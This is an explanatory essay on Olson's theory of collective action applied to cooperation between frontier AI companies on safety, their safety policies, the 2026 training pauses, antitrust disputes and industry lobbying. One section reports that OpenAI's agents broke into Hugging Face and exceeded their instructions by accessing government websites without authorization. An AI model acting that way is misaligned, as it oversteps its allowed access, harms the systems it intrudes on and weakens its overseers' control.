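# Mancur Olson's logic of collective action applied to AI companies and AI lobbying

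## What did Mancur Olson argue about when groups act on their shared interests?

The logic of collective action is a theory in economics and political science about when people who share an interest will work together to advance it. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the American economist Mancur Olson (1965) argued that members of a large group will usually not act for their common interest, even if all of them would gain, unless someone compels them or offers each contributor a separate reward. He argued that small groups do better, though they also tend to do less than would be best for them. *Olson's Logic of Collective Action at fifty* (Pecorino, 2015) notes the book's enormous influence on both disciplines. Economists and sociologists still dispute how far Olson's claim about group size holds.

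When Olson wrote, many social scientists assumed that people with a common interest would organize to pursue it. Political scientists such as Arthur Bentley and David Truman had built a "group theory" of American politics on that assumption. Truman argued that even an inactive group had influence, because politicians knew it would organize and punish them if they seriously damaged its interests. The assumption seemed to follow from self-interest, since people who pursue their own interests would also pursue one they share.

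Olson argued that people with a shared interest will not necessarily act together to advance it. Each member wants the group to achieve its goal but would rather the others contributed, and each will benefit whether or not they contribute. He assumed that members agree completely on the goal and how to reach it, so that disagreement could not explain their failure to act.

### Collective goods and free riding

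A collective good is a benefit that nobody can feasibly withhold from any member of a group once someone has provided it. National defence is one, and so is a tariff that protects every firm in an industry. Whether a good is collective depends on the group. A parade is a collective good for people whose windows overlook the route, but not for people who must buy a seat in the stands. Free riding means enjoying a collective good without helping to pay for it.

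Olson took his model from the competitive market. All the firms in an industry want a high price, but each gains by selling more, and together they drive the price down. He argued that a producer who won't cut output to raise the industry's price has no better reason to give money to a lobby seeking a government price support. He used the state to test whether loyalty could overcome this problem. Despite patriotism, shared culture and the obvious value of law and order, no major state in modern history has supported itself through voluntary contributions.

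Suppose each of 1,000 people can pay $10 to produce something worth $100 to the whole group, or $0.10 to each member. If everyone pays, each person receives $100 and ends up $90 better off. But each person's own payment returns only $0.10 to them, whatever the others do, so each does better by keeping the $10. This is a collective action problem because everyone would gain if all cooperated, but each person expects to do better by not cooperating. It has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma with many players, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Free Rider Problem*.

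### Whether anyone pays, and how much they buy

Small groups sometimes escape, and Olson used a little algebra to find out when. Let V_g be the gain to the whole group from a collective good, C its total cost, and F_i the fraction of the group's gain that goes to member i. That member's own gain is then F_i × V_g. Paying the whole bill alone is worthwhile if this exceeds C, or, after dividing both sides by V_g, if

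F_i > C/V_g.

Olson presumed that the group would get the good if any member met this condition. He did not treat this as certain, because if several members were willing to pay, each might hold back, hoping another would pay first.

Suppose a good brings a group 100 and costs 10, so that C/V_g is 0.1. In an industry of five equal firms, each firm gains 20, so any one of them could pay the full cost and still come out 10 ahead. If the group is instead a thousand equal citizens, each gains 0.1 and none will pay 10 for the good, even though the group as a whole would be 90 better off in both cases.

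The second result concerns quantity. Most collective goods come in amounts: more or less lobbying, a larger or smaller tax rebate. Call the amount T. A member who buys alone keeps buying until the next unit brings that member no more than it costs:

F_i(dV_g/dT) = dC/dT.

Here dV_g/dT is the extra gain to the group from a little more of the good, and dC/dT is the extra cost. The group would do best where dV_g/dT = dC/dT, without the fraction F_i. Since F_i is less than one, the individual stops providing the good before that point.

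Suppose the group's total gain is V_g = 40√T and the cost is C = T, where T is the amount of the collective good. An extra unit then adds about 20/√T to the group's gain and 1 to the cost, so the best amount for the group is 400 units. A member who receives a quarter of the gain sets 5/√T equal to 1 and buys only 25 units. That member pays 25 for a gain of 50, while the others gain 150 without paying. The group's net gain is 175, compared with 400 at the best amount. A start-up cost of 30 would prevent even this purchase, since the member would have to pay 55 for a gain of 50. Olson expected such initial costs in almost every case, partly because a group must often create an organization before it can obtain anything.

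A smaller member, with a fifth of the gain, would have bought 16 units alone, but it buys none because the largest member already provides 25 for free. The largest member pays the whole cost and gets only a quarter of the benefit. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, though he regretted the word's moral overtones. Bargaining does not easily correct the imbalance. If the large member threatens to cut back unless the small ones pay, they have little reason to believe it, because the cut would hurt the large member most. Olson suggested that the same logic could explain why large countries pay disproportionate shares of the costs of NATO and the United Nations.

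The group reaches its best amount if each member's share of the cost of every additional unit equals its share of the benefit. The member with a quarter of the gain then compares 5/√T, its gain from one more unit, with a quarter of the unit cost, and wants 400 units like everyone else. But somebody has to negotiate such an agreement and hold the members to it.

### Three kinds of group

Olson sorted groups into three types by their members' incentives to contribute. In a privileged group, at least one member gains enough from the collective good to pay its whole cost alone. The five firms above are an example, and such a group may need no organization. In an intermediate group, no member would pay alone, but the others notice if one stops contributing. Their own burden rises, so they may stop too, and a member who foresees this may keep paying. Olson thought the outcome was indeterminate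 and held that such a group needs at least tacit coordination. A latent group is so large that no single member's contribution makes a noticeable difference, so the others don't react when someone stops contributing, and no member has a reason to contribute.

No fixed number of members separates one type of group from another. A group with one very large member is more likely to obtain its collective good than a group of the same size whose members are equal. Whether members notice each other's contributions also depends on the information they have, and Olson allowed that a group could publicize who had contributed and who had not. Larger groups are still at a disadvantage, because each member gets a smaller share of a given benefit, a few members are less likely to find it worthwhile to act for the rest, and it is harder to find people and get them to agree.

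Olson's argument holds even if people are unselfish. He compared an altruist in a latent group to a man who tries to hold back a flood with a pail. A farmer who cared only about other farmers would still see no point in cutting his harvest to raise the price of wheat, because no other farmer would notice the effect.

### Who the members want in the group

Firms usually want fewer rivals in their market, but lobbies usually welcome new members. Olson explained this difference by the kind of benefit each group seeks. He called a high market price an exclusive collective good, a shared benefit in fixed supply, because customers will buy only so much at a given price and what one firm sells another cannot. He called a favourable law an inclusive collective good, a shared benefit that grows with the group. A tax cut for an industry is worth just as much to one firm when another also receives it,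 and the newcomer may help pay for the campaign, so firms that compete for customers can still lobby together.

Exclusive goods are hard to secure by agreement, even among a few firms. If all but one cut output to raise the price, the remaining firm can sell more and take the gain, unless its costs rise steeply as it produces more. An agreement therefore usually needs every firm, which gives each one something close to a veto and lets it demand most of the profit in return for joining. Since every firm can try this, Olson expected hard bargaining and frequent failure. A lobby for an inclusive good can usually go ahead without the holdouts, who take nothing away from the firms that pay for it.

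Without an agreement among firms, a firm will restrain its output only if its market share is large enough. In Olson's simplified case, with no production costs and no reaction from rivals, that share must at least equal the elasticity of demand (the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by one per cent). If the elasticity is a quarter, cutting total output by one per cent raises the price by about four per cent, and a firm with a quarter of the market has reason to stop expanding. In an industry of a thousand equal firms, the elasticity would have to be a thousandth or less for any firm to restrain its output.

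### Selective incentives and the by-product theory

Olson explained the existence of large lobbies by selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person contributes. An incentive may be a fine, a members-only service, or the respect or contempt of colleagues. Social pressure works best among people who know one another, so a large organization can use it mainly if it is made up of small local branches. To change behaviour, an incentive must be worth more to the member than what they give up by contributing.

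An organization that only lobbies has no such incentives to offer. Olson concluded that large economic lobbies are by-products of organizations that people join for some other reason. Labor unions could make membership a condition of employment. The American Medical Association helped its members fight malpractice suits and published a journal that 89 per cent of doctors received, according to one Michigan survey.

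Olson's most detailed case is the American Farm Bureau Federation, a farm lobby that grew out of county associations. Many states had required counties to form these associations before they could get a county agent, an official who taught farmers better methods, and members got priority on the agent's time. The federation had 466,000 members in 1921. It then helped to win laws that farmers liked, yet by 1933 it had only 163,000 members. Olson attributed the loss to a new agreement that limited the work agents could do for the bureau, which gave farmers less reason to join. Membership later passed 1.5 million as state bureaus set up insurance companies and cooperatives that generally kept their benefits for members. This sequence is hard to reconcile with the idea that farmers joined for the lobbying, although many other things changed in American farming over those decades. Olson also wrote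 that it would tend to refute his theory if the National Farmers Organization, which did not offer insurance or similar services, managed to keep prices up by persuading farmers to withhold their crops, without violence or other selective incentives.

Businesses can organize more easily than larger groups. Of 1,247 organizations in an index of Washington lobbies for 1946 to 1949, 825 represented business. Olson attributed this to the division of business into industries, each with few enough firms to count as a privileged or intermediate group. He cited the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider's finding that 153 of 421 trade associations in metal products had fewer than 20 members. A large firm that wants a rule benefiting only itself has no collective action problem.

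Olson considered the business community as a whole a latent group, so he did not conclude that it rules. The National Association of Manufacturers tried to represent all of industry, but about five per cent of its members supplied about half its money. By Olson's account, individual industries won tariffs and tax loopholes, while business in general failed to stop progressive taxation and welfare legislation.

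Olson called consumers, taxpayers, migrant farm workers and people with an interest in peace the "forgotten groups." He thought they fitted his argument best because they were among the largest groups in the country but had no lobby to match those of their opponents.

Olson was more cautious about lobbies with moral or religious aims. He saw that his theory could be stretched to cover charity by saying that donors get a feeling of personal worth that non-donors don't, but it would then fit any behaviour and no evidence could refute it. He recommended psychology for explaining why people keep working for lost causes. He did note that the economic logic might apply to mass movements in one case, when members believe that success would bring an enormous or infinite benefit. Even a minute share of that benefit, or a tiny increase in its probability, could then outweigh what they give up to take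 part.

### The dispute over group size

Olson's claim that larger groups do worse has drawn the most criticism. In 1988 the sociologists Oliver and Marwell, in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, argued that it depends on whether a good costs more as more people share it. Shared computer terminals are a good of this kind. If a new terminal costs $500 and ten colleagues share the benefit equally, one of them would have to value full access at $5,000 or more to buy it alone. With a hundred colleagues, the figure is $50,000. Other goods cost the same however many people benefit, which economists call jointness of supply. A campaign for a tax exemption, for example, may cost the same whether it helps one company or a thousand.

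Olson's own formula supports them. In the earlier example, a fixed gain of 100 was split first among five firms and then among a thousand citizens, so each citizen gained only 0.1. Suppose instead that each citizen gains 20, as each firm did, and the cost stays at 10. The group's gain is then 20,000. Each citizen's fraction of that gain is only 0.001, but C/V_g is even smaller, at 0.0005, so any citizen would pay the full cost alone. A larger group weakens the motive to contribute only if it also reduces each member's gain or raises the cost.

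When the cost of a good doesn't rise with the size of the group, size can even help, because a larger group is more likely to include someone unusually willing to pay. Oliver and Marwell supposed that one person in a hundred would pay for a good alone. A group of 10 then has about a 10 per cent chance of including such a person, a group of 100 has about a 60 per cent chance, and a group of 1,000 is almost certain to include one. They also considered a $125 purchase that members must fund together, where the average member will give $5. If everyone will give the same amount, it takes 25 contributors. If a few members will give much more than the rest, 15 contributors are enough in a group of 100, and seven in a group of 10,000.

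Olson anticipated part of this in a footnote. He granted that a large group could get a little of a good if it was so cheap that one member would buy it anyway, but he thought such cases were rare and added that the amount would fall absurdly short. The second worked example supports him on the shortfall. The member who bought 25 units had a personal gain of 10√T. If a thousand people each had that same gain, each would still buy only 25, while the best amount for the group would rise from 400 to 25 million. His claim that such cases are rare is less convincing, because much lobbying, his main subject, has nearly fixed costs.

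A larger group can also produce more when members must divide the benefit, even though each member gives less, if effort gets harder quickly enough as a person gives more. Suppose each unit of effort adds 100 to a prize that the members split equally, and each works until the next unit costs them as much as it returns to them. If the cost of the next unit rises in proportion to effort, four members give 25 units each and a hundred members give one each, so both groups give 100 units in total. If it rises with the square of effort, four members give five units each, for a total of 20, while a hundred still give one each, for a total of 100. If it rises more slowly than effort, the smaller group produces more, as Olson expected.

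Laboratory evidence also counts against a simple rule that larger groups are worse at providing collective goods. Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues (2018) ran experiments with groups of up to 100 people and found that large groups, in which one person's contribution made almost no difference, could provide a collective good as successfully as small groups. People evidently cooperate more than narrow self-interest would lead them to. But the experimenters had already gathered the participants and explained the choice to them, which a real group must do for itself, and a hundred people is far fewer than the consumers of a country.

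In a 1971 appendix, Olson accepted two points from other critics. The first was that a political entrepreneur, someone who gains by organizing others, may arrange a bargain in a small group or invent selective incentives for a large one. The second, from the economist Richard Wagner, was that politicians in a democracy may serve people who have no lobby in order to win their votes. Olson agreed that votes give such people some influence, but replied that the special-interest laws democracies pass are evidence of how much organization matters. Later critics have gone further than Wagner and argued that diffuse interests, small stakes spread over many people, often win.

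Fifty years later, reviewers no longer treated group size as decisive by itself. Sandler (2015), in *Collective action*, argued that whether Olson's propositions hold depends on factors such as whether members compete for the benefit, how much they must give up to take part, and how their efforts combine. Efforts may add up, or the weakest effort may set the level for everyone, as the lowest stretch of a dike sets the level of flood protection. Congleton (2015), in *The Logic of Collective Action and beyond*, argued that politics, technology and culture help determine how many privileged and latent groups a society has. For example, cheaper communication lowers the cost of organizing, which Olson saw as an obstacle for large groups.

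Olson's claim that groups undersupply shared goods has held up better than his rule about group size. In a group of any size, contributors who weigh only their own gain stop too soon, including the willing few in Oliver and Marwell's examples. Oliver and Marwell agreed with Olson that collective action almost never consists of tiny contributions from thousands of isolated people. They found it where a few members with large stakes and ample resources know one another. A large group is therefore at a disadvantage chiefly when each member's stake is small compared with the cost of acting and no member has a much stronger interest or many more resources than the rest. Most consumers who pay a little more because of a tariff are in this position, but few of the manufacturers who asked for it are.

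## Can a few competing AI companies cooperate on safety?

Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, so on Olson's account they should find it easier to act together than a large group would. But each risks falling behind if it is careful and its rivals are not. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) examined this problem in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* while all three were at OpenAI, one of the companies concerned. They used "responsible development" to mean testing a system's safety and security, assessing its effects on society, and being willing to delay or abandon it if the risks were too high.

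### Why a race can lower spending on safety

Companies in most industries have three outside reasons to make safe products. Customers avoid dangerous ones, courts make firms pay for harm, and regulators set rules. Askell and colleagues thought all three might be too weak for AI. Customers cannot easily judge the safety of a complex model, and its developers and regulators may struggle too. Much of the harm may fall on people who never bought the product. A disaster could also cost more than the company can pay, so it has too little reason to guard against the worst outcomes. Good rules are hard to write for a technology that changes quickly, and companies can move to another country to avoid them.

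Competition can weaken these incentives further. Suppose several companies are building similar systems, and coming first is worth more than coming second. A company that cuts its safety testing can move faster and improve its expected place, which gives the others a reason to cut theirs. If they all do, they finish in much the same order as before, but with riskier systems. Drug companies also gain from speed, and Askell and colleagues asked why those companies don't race to the bottom in the same way. They thought the most plausible answer was that regulation, liability and market pressure already make carelessness expensive in older industries.

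The argument assumes that the first company to develop a system gains at least a moderate advantage. Askell and colleagues acknowledged that this may be false, since later entrants can learn from the leader's research and, according to some studies, often do better. They analyzed pessimistic scenarios and made no forecast. The distance between companies also matters, because a company far ahead of its rivals has less reason to trade safety for speed than one with a competitor close behind.

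### A game between two companies

Askell and colleagues used a simple game to show when a company will cooperate. Cooperating means keeping up an acceptable level of investment in responsible development, and defecting means falling below it. The first company's payoffs are:

| | Second company cooperates | Second company defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First company cooperates** | a | b |
| **First company defects** | c | d |

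Let p be the probability, in the first company's judgement, that the second will cooperate. The first company then does better by cooperating if

pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d.

Suppose a company gets 10 if it and its rival both cooperate on safety, −4 if only it cooperates, 8 if only it defects, and 2 if both defect. If p is the chance that the rival cooperates, cooperating yields 14p − 4 on average and defecting yields 6p + 2, so the company does better by cooperating only if p is above 75 per cent. Two companies that each put the chance at 70 per cent will both defect and get 2, although both could have had 10. A penalty that cuts the payoff for exploiting a careful rival from 8 to 4 lowers the threshold to 50 per cent. If the penalty applies to all defection and also cuts the payoff for mutual defection from 2 to −2, the threshold falls to 25 per cent.

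No amount of trust is enough if c exceeds a and d exceeds b, which makes the situation a prisoner's dilemma. If c were 12, for example, the company would do better by defecting whatever its rival did. Companies can still cooperate if they meet repeatedly, because each can reward cooperation and retaliate against defection. Askell and colleagues warned that very rapid progress in AI might leave companies few chances to do so.

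Cooperation becomes more likely in this model with greater trust (a higher p), a larger gain from mutual cooperation (a higher a), a smaller loss from cooperating alone (a higher b), a smaller gain from exploiting a cooperator (a lower c), or a worse result if everyone defects (a lower d). In the example, changing any one of the four payoffs by 4 in the direction listed reduces the confidence needed from 75 to 50 per cent.

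Askell and colleagues recommended four strategies: correcting false beliefs about AI development, working together on shared research problems, opening development to outside scrutiny, and rewarding high safety standards or penalizing low ones. Olson would have called such a reward a selective incentive, and early access to new computing hardware could be one. They also compared self-regulation in the American nuclear and chemical industries. The nuclear scheme has a better reputation, perhaps because a government regulator can monitor it and impose penalties.

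Askell and colleagues do not cite Olson. They take their definition of a collective action problem from the philosopher Jon Elster, who drew on the economist Thomas Schelling, and they also use work by the sociologist Douglas Heckathorn. Their model has two players and does not vary group size. They leave the effect of the number of developers to further research.

### Sharing research and holding back products

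Olson's distinction between exclusive and inclusive goods can be applied to AI, although he did not write about it. Holding back a product resembles restricting output to keep prices high. Everyone may gain from the lower risk, but rivals can take the customers and the technical lead that a cautious company gives up. A pact to slow down therefore needs nearly every serious competitor to join, and any of them can profit by staying out.

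Shared safety research is closer to an inclusive good. A method that stops a model from helping make a biological weapon works just as well for one company when another uses it too. Companies that want to share can also start without the ones that don't. The fit is imperfect because sharing research may reveal how a company trains its models, and a company that sells itself on safety gives up an advantage by sharing. Even so, their small number should help companies share knowledge more than it helps them exercise restraint.

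Companies have made more progress on sharing information. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, in 2023. In March 2025 all its members agreed to exchange information about threats, weaknesses in their models and worrying new capabilities, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. In June 2026 testimony, the Forum's executive director, Meserole (2026), listed its members as the four founders, Amazon and Meta. Elon Musk's AI company, now called SpaceXAI, was not a member, but its absence did not stop the others from cooperating.

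This cooperation requires fairly little sacrifice, however. Sharing under the agreement is voluntary, so signing it doesn't show how much a company tells its rivals. In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google announced plans to use the Forum against Chinese theft of their technology, according to *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a policy brief from the think tank FDD. Preventing theft protects their own profits, so these plans are weak evidence that they would make sacrifices for public safety.

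### Promises to governments

Companies have also made voluntary commitments, which are public promises about safety that no law enforces. In 2023 leading developers made eight to the White House. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on how far their public behaviour matched these promises. The average score was 54 per cent, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83 per cent. Another version of the paper gives an average of 17 per cent for securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

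The scores are based on what companies disclose, so a company that protects its weights but keeps its methods secret may score badly. The scores also cannot show what a company would have done without the promise. But they help companies and the public notice who is not contributing, which Olson thought important in groups of intermediate size.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies promised to write policies explaining how they would assess their models' risks and when they would act to reduce those risks. The US had no binding rules to make them follow through, as Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* pointed out that year. Laws in California, New York and the European Union have since built on such policies, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organization GovAI.

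### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Anthropic's policy offers a clearer test of restraint because the company made a costly promise and later withdrew it. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic still promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks at acceptable levels. GovAI explained that the original 2023 policy had committed the company to pause if it could not put those safeguards in place in time.

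Anthropic dropped this pledge in February 2026. One executive said that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead," according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, attributed the change to "a collective action problem." It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

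This claim goes beyond the 2019 model, in which a company that cooperates alone harms itself. Anthropic argued that such a company could also make the world less safe. That would be true only if the company that paused was more careful than those that overtook it, and every company may believe that it is the more careful one. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation had not yet arisen, so it gave up the pledge because of what it expected rivals to do.

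The policy now contains three commitments that depend on competitors. The first two concern models that could, roughly speaking, replace Anthropic's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
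- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall level of risk reduction, and delay if necessary.
- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

The second commitment requires a great deal of trust, since one careless competitor would release Anthropic from it. Anthropic also expects that it often won't have enough information to tell whether a commitment applies. But it said it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances.

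OpenAI's documents give evidence both for and against cooperation. In its 2018 charter, which Askell and colleagues quoted, it promised to stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. But since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, has allowed it to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, announce the change publicly, judge that relaxing its safeguards won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival. In August 2026 the company said it would revise the framework.

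### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI held back in 2026 without a pact. In July, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI also had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the highest level of hacking ability in its framework. In August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. It reported great cost and delays to its research, and estimated that monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing power used by the activity it monitored.

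In September OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorization. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the company also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

These pauses may have made other people safer at OpenAI's expense, but the company also had strong reasons of its own to pause. Its systems had failed, and another break-in could have driven away customers or led to lawsuits. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), on the website of Rep. Lieu's office, reports that US lawmakers were already working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill. The company was also short of computing power, so a pause in training could have freed capacity for paying customers. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI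 seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan.

In the two-company game, dangers of this kind lower c and d, the payoffs from defecting. If c falls below a and d falls below b, a company does better by being careful even if its rival is not, so it doesn't need to trust its rival. Olson's privileged group is similar, because one member gains enough from the shared benefit to provide it alone. In September OpenAI said that training would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, a condition that did not depend on its rivals. Self-interest is therefore enough to explain the pauses, though concern for others may also have played a part. The pauses would look more altruistic if OpenAI had stopped when only its rivals' models had misbehaved.

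### Antitrust law and a joint slowdown

A joint pause also faces a legal obstacle, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors that limit competition. Siddiqui reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed a possible pause with rival companies at a staff meeting in September 2026. Soon afterwards, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called for companies to improve their models more slowly.

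*Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let competitors talk about safety. He also wanted companies to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. Altman promised within a day that OpenAI would do this too. Evaluators who can publish what they find could raise trust between the companies, because each would have better evidence of what the others were doing.

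Altman soon added that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption or for legislation. Stan (2026) reported in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed the next day that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. On 18 September four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging an illegal agreement to slow the improvement of competing products. In their complaint, they treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the response to it as an acceptance, and they do not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

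In their 2019 paper, Askell and colleagues urged companies to be open about their plans, since each is more likely to cooperate if it expects the others to do so. The subscribers are now using that kind of openness as evidence of collusion in their suit. Askell and colleagues also distinguished cooperating on safety from agreeing to stop competing in research. An agreement to slow the improvement of models is harder to defend with that distinction, because it limits competition in research.

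Critics suspected that the companies would gain from a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that when Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A joint slowdown could protect the leader's position even if its fears were sincere. AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, a request the Trump administration described as "moat-digging," according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse.

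The companies may not need an antitrust exemption for much of their safety work. The lawyer Evan Miller argued in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves them more room to cooperate than the debate suggests, through several routes with different degrees of protection and oversight. These routes may be enough for companies that want to share research or compare safeguards, but they could not legalize a slowdown that the law forbids.

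The record so far fits the prediction that sharing is easier than restraint. But sharing also costs less and carries less legal risk, so we can't tell from the record how much of the difference is due to the rivalry Olson described. In November, Amodei (2026) turned to principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. A law could bind companies that would refuse to join a pact, and companies could obey it without making an agreement with their competitors.

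## Why is the AI industry better organized to lobby than the public?

Companies lobby over the AI laws that would bind them. On Olson's account, they start with a large advantage over the public because there are few of them and each has a lot of money at stake. A favourable law is also an inclusive good, meaning that one company's benefit doesn't reduce another's, so market rivals can become allies.

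Suppose a weak federal law would save each of six AI companies $50 million and cost 100 million households $3 each. Each side has $300 million at stake. If a campaign costs $10 million, any one of the companies would profit from paying for it alone, even though its five rivals would benefit for free. The households could match that campaign for ten cents each. But somebody would have to find them, explain the bill and collect the money, and a household with $3 to lose has little reason even to read about it.

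The public's stake in AI may be far larger than $3 per person, since people could lose their jobs or be harmed in a disaster. The free-rider problem remains, because one more letter or donation still hardly changes the chance that a bill passes. But a larger stake makes it more likely that a few people will do much more than their share.

Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, used Olson's theory to describe a race between policymakers and the AI industry. Policymakers learn what rules AI needs mostly by seeing how people use it, and while they learn, the industry grows richer and better able to resist them. Callander added that political power depends not only on wealth but also on how many voters an industry and its suppliers employ, where those voters live, and how much the public sympathizes with the industry. AI companies are weaker on public sympathy. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI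 Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) cites a Gallup poll in which 70 per cent of Americans opposed building AI data centers in their area.

### Lobbying alone and lobbying together

A very large company can lobby profitably without any allies. It also avoids much of the start-up cost that Olson expected to hold groups back. Meta, Google and Microsoft employed lobbyists long before ChatGPT appeared, and could add AI to those lobbyists' work. The newer companies had to set up lobbying operations from scratch, but they had the money to do it. OpenAI hired its first in-house lobbyist in 2023 and spent $380,000 on lobbying that year, then $1.13 million in 2024, according to the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group.

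Companies can also hire lobbying firms that already have political contacts. In the second quarter of 2026, 31 lobbyists worked for firms that represented at least two of six companies (Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI), according to Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). This shows that market rivals can use the same contacts, though sharing a firm doesn't prove that they ran a joint campaign.

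AI companies can also lobby through existing trade associations. Two of them, TechNet and NetChoice, together spent $500,000 on federal lobbying that quarter, about a twelfth of what Meta spent alone. Associations may matter more than their budgets suggest. Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). One expert reported that associations generally lobbied against any regulation of general-purpose AI, and others thought the largest companies had the most control over associations' positions. Even so, lawmakers may take an association's position for the consensus of a whole industry.

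### How much the companies spend

Companies disclose their federal lobbying costs every quarter. Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics, used these filings to compare the six companies. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) gives lower figures for Google and Microsoft, perhaps because it included fewer filings.

| Federal lobbying, April to June 2026 | Issue One | Axios |
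|---|---|---|
| Meta | nearly $6 million | $5.99 million |
| Alphabet (Google) | $5.3 million | $3.57 million |
| Microsoft | about $3 million | $2.69 million |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million | nearly $2 million |
| Nvidia | $1.25 million | not given |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million | $1.2 million |

The six companies employed 324 lobbyists that quarter, about three for every five members of Congress. They had employed 307 in the first quarter, according to Fortune (2026).

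Spending stayed high in the third quarter. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reported that Meta spent $5.9 million, again the most of any large technology company. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, up 23 per cent from the second quarter, according to the Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). That increase implies a second-quarter total of about $6.1 million, but Issue One's figures for the same companies and quarter add up to $4.4 million. The two organizations evidently counted differently, so their figures can't be combined to show a rise from $4.4 million to $7.5 million.

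These totals include lobbying on every subject. Meta's lobbyists worked on child safety, privacy and energy as well as AI. Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI work alone in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Microsoft, Meta and Google spent the most.

Industry organizations hired 85 per cent of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023, according to research that Wei and colleagues cite. That share may have changed, because Anthropic started lobbying in 2024 and the other companies have expanded. It is still the clearest evidence of an imbalance between the companies and their opponents, since a spending total for the companies covers only one side.

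A company may also spend more on lobbying because the government is acting against it, which could explain the record spending by both Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic set its record in the second quarter of 2026, which included June, when the Commerce Department imposed export controls on the company and its models went offline. OpenAI set its own record while the government was delaying the release of its latest model.

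Issue One argued that the industry's money had bought it access. It cited the appointment of Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang to a White House advisory council on AI, and White House intervention that spared Zuckerberg and Google's chief executive from a Senate hearing. But a president who wants advice on AI has reason to consult the heads of the largest companies whether or not they lobby. The intervention is better evidence of favourable treatment, though it doesn't show that lobbying was the cause.

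### Money for elections

The AI industry now spends more on elections than on lobbying. The Campaign Legal Center found that AI companies, executives and investors had given over $180 million to super PACs and "dark money" groups by 29 September 2026, before the midterm elections. A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. Dark money groups spend on elections without revealing their donors.

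The $180 million came from both sides of the debate over regulation. The donors include OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and its co-founder Greg Brockman, but also Anthropic. *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a super PAC that supports regulation. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety, was therefore wrong to tell POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation."

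The best-known group on the other side is Leading the Future. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) lists Brockman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz among the group's funders. Leading the Future wants a single national framework for AI to replace state rules, and it tries to defeat lawmakers who push for tougher regulation. Supporters of a national framework argue that 50 sets of rules would slow American companies and help China.

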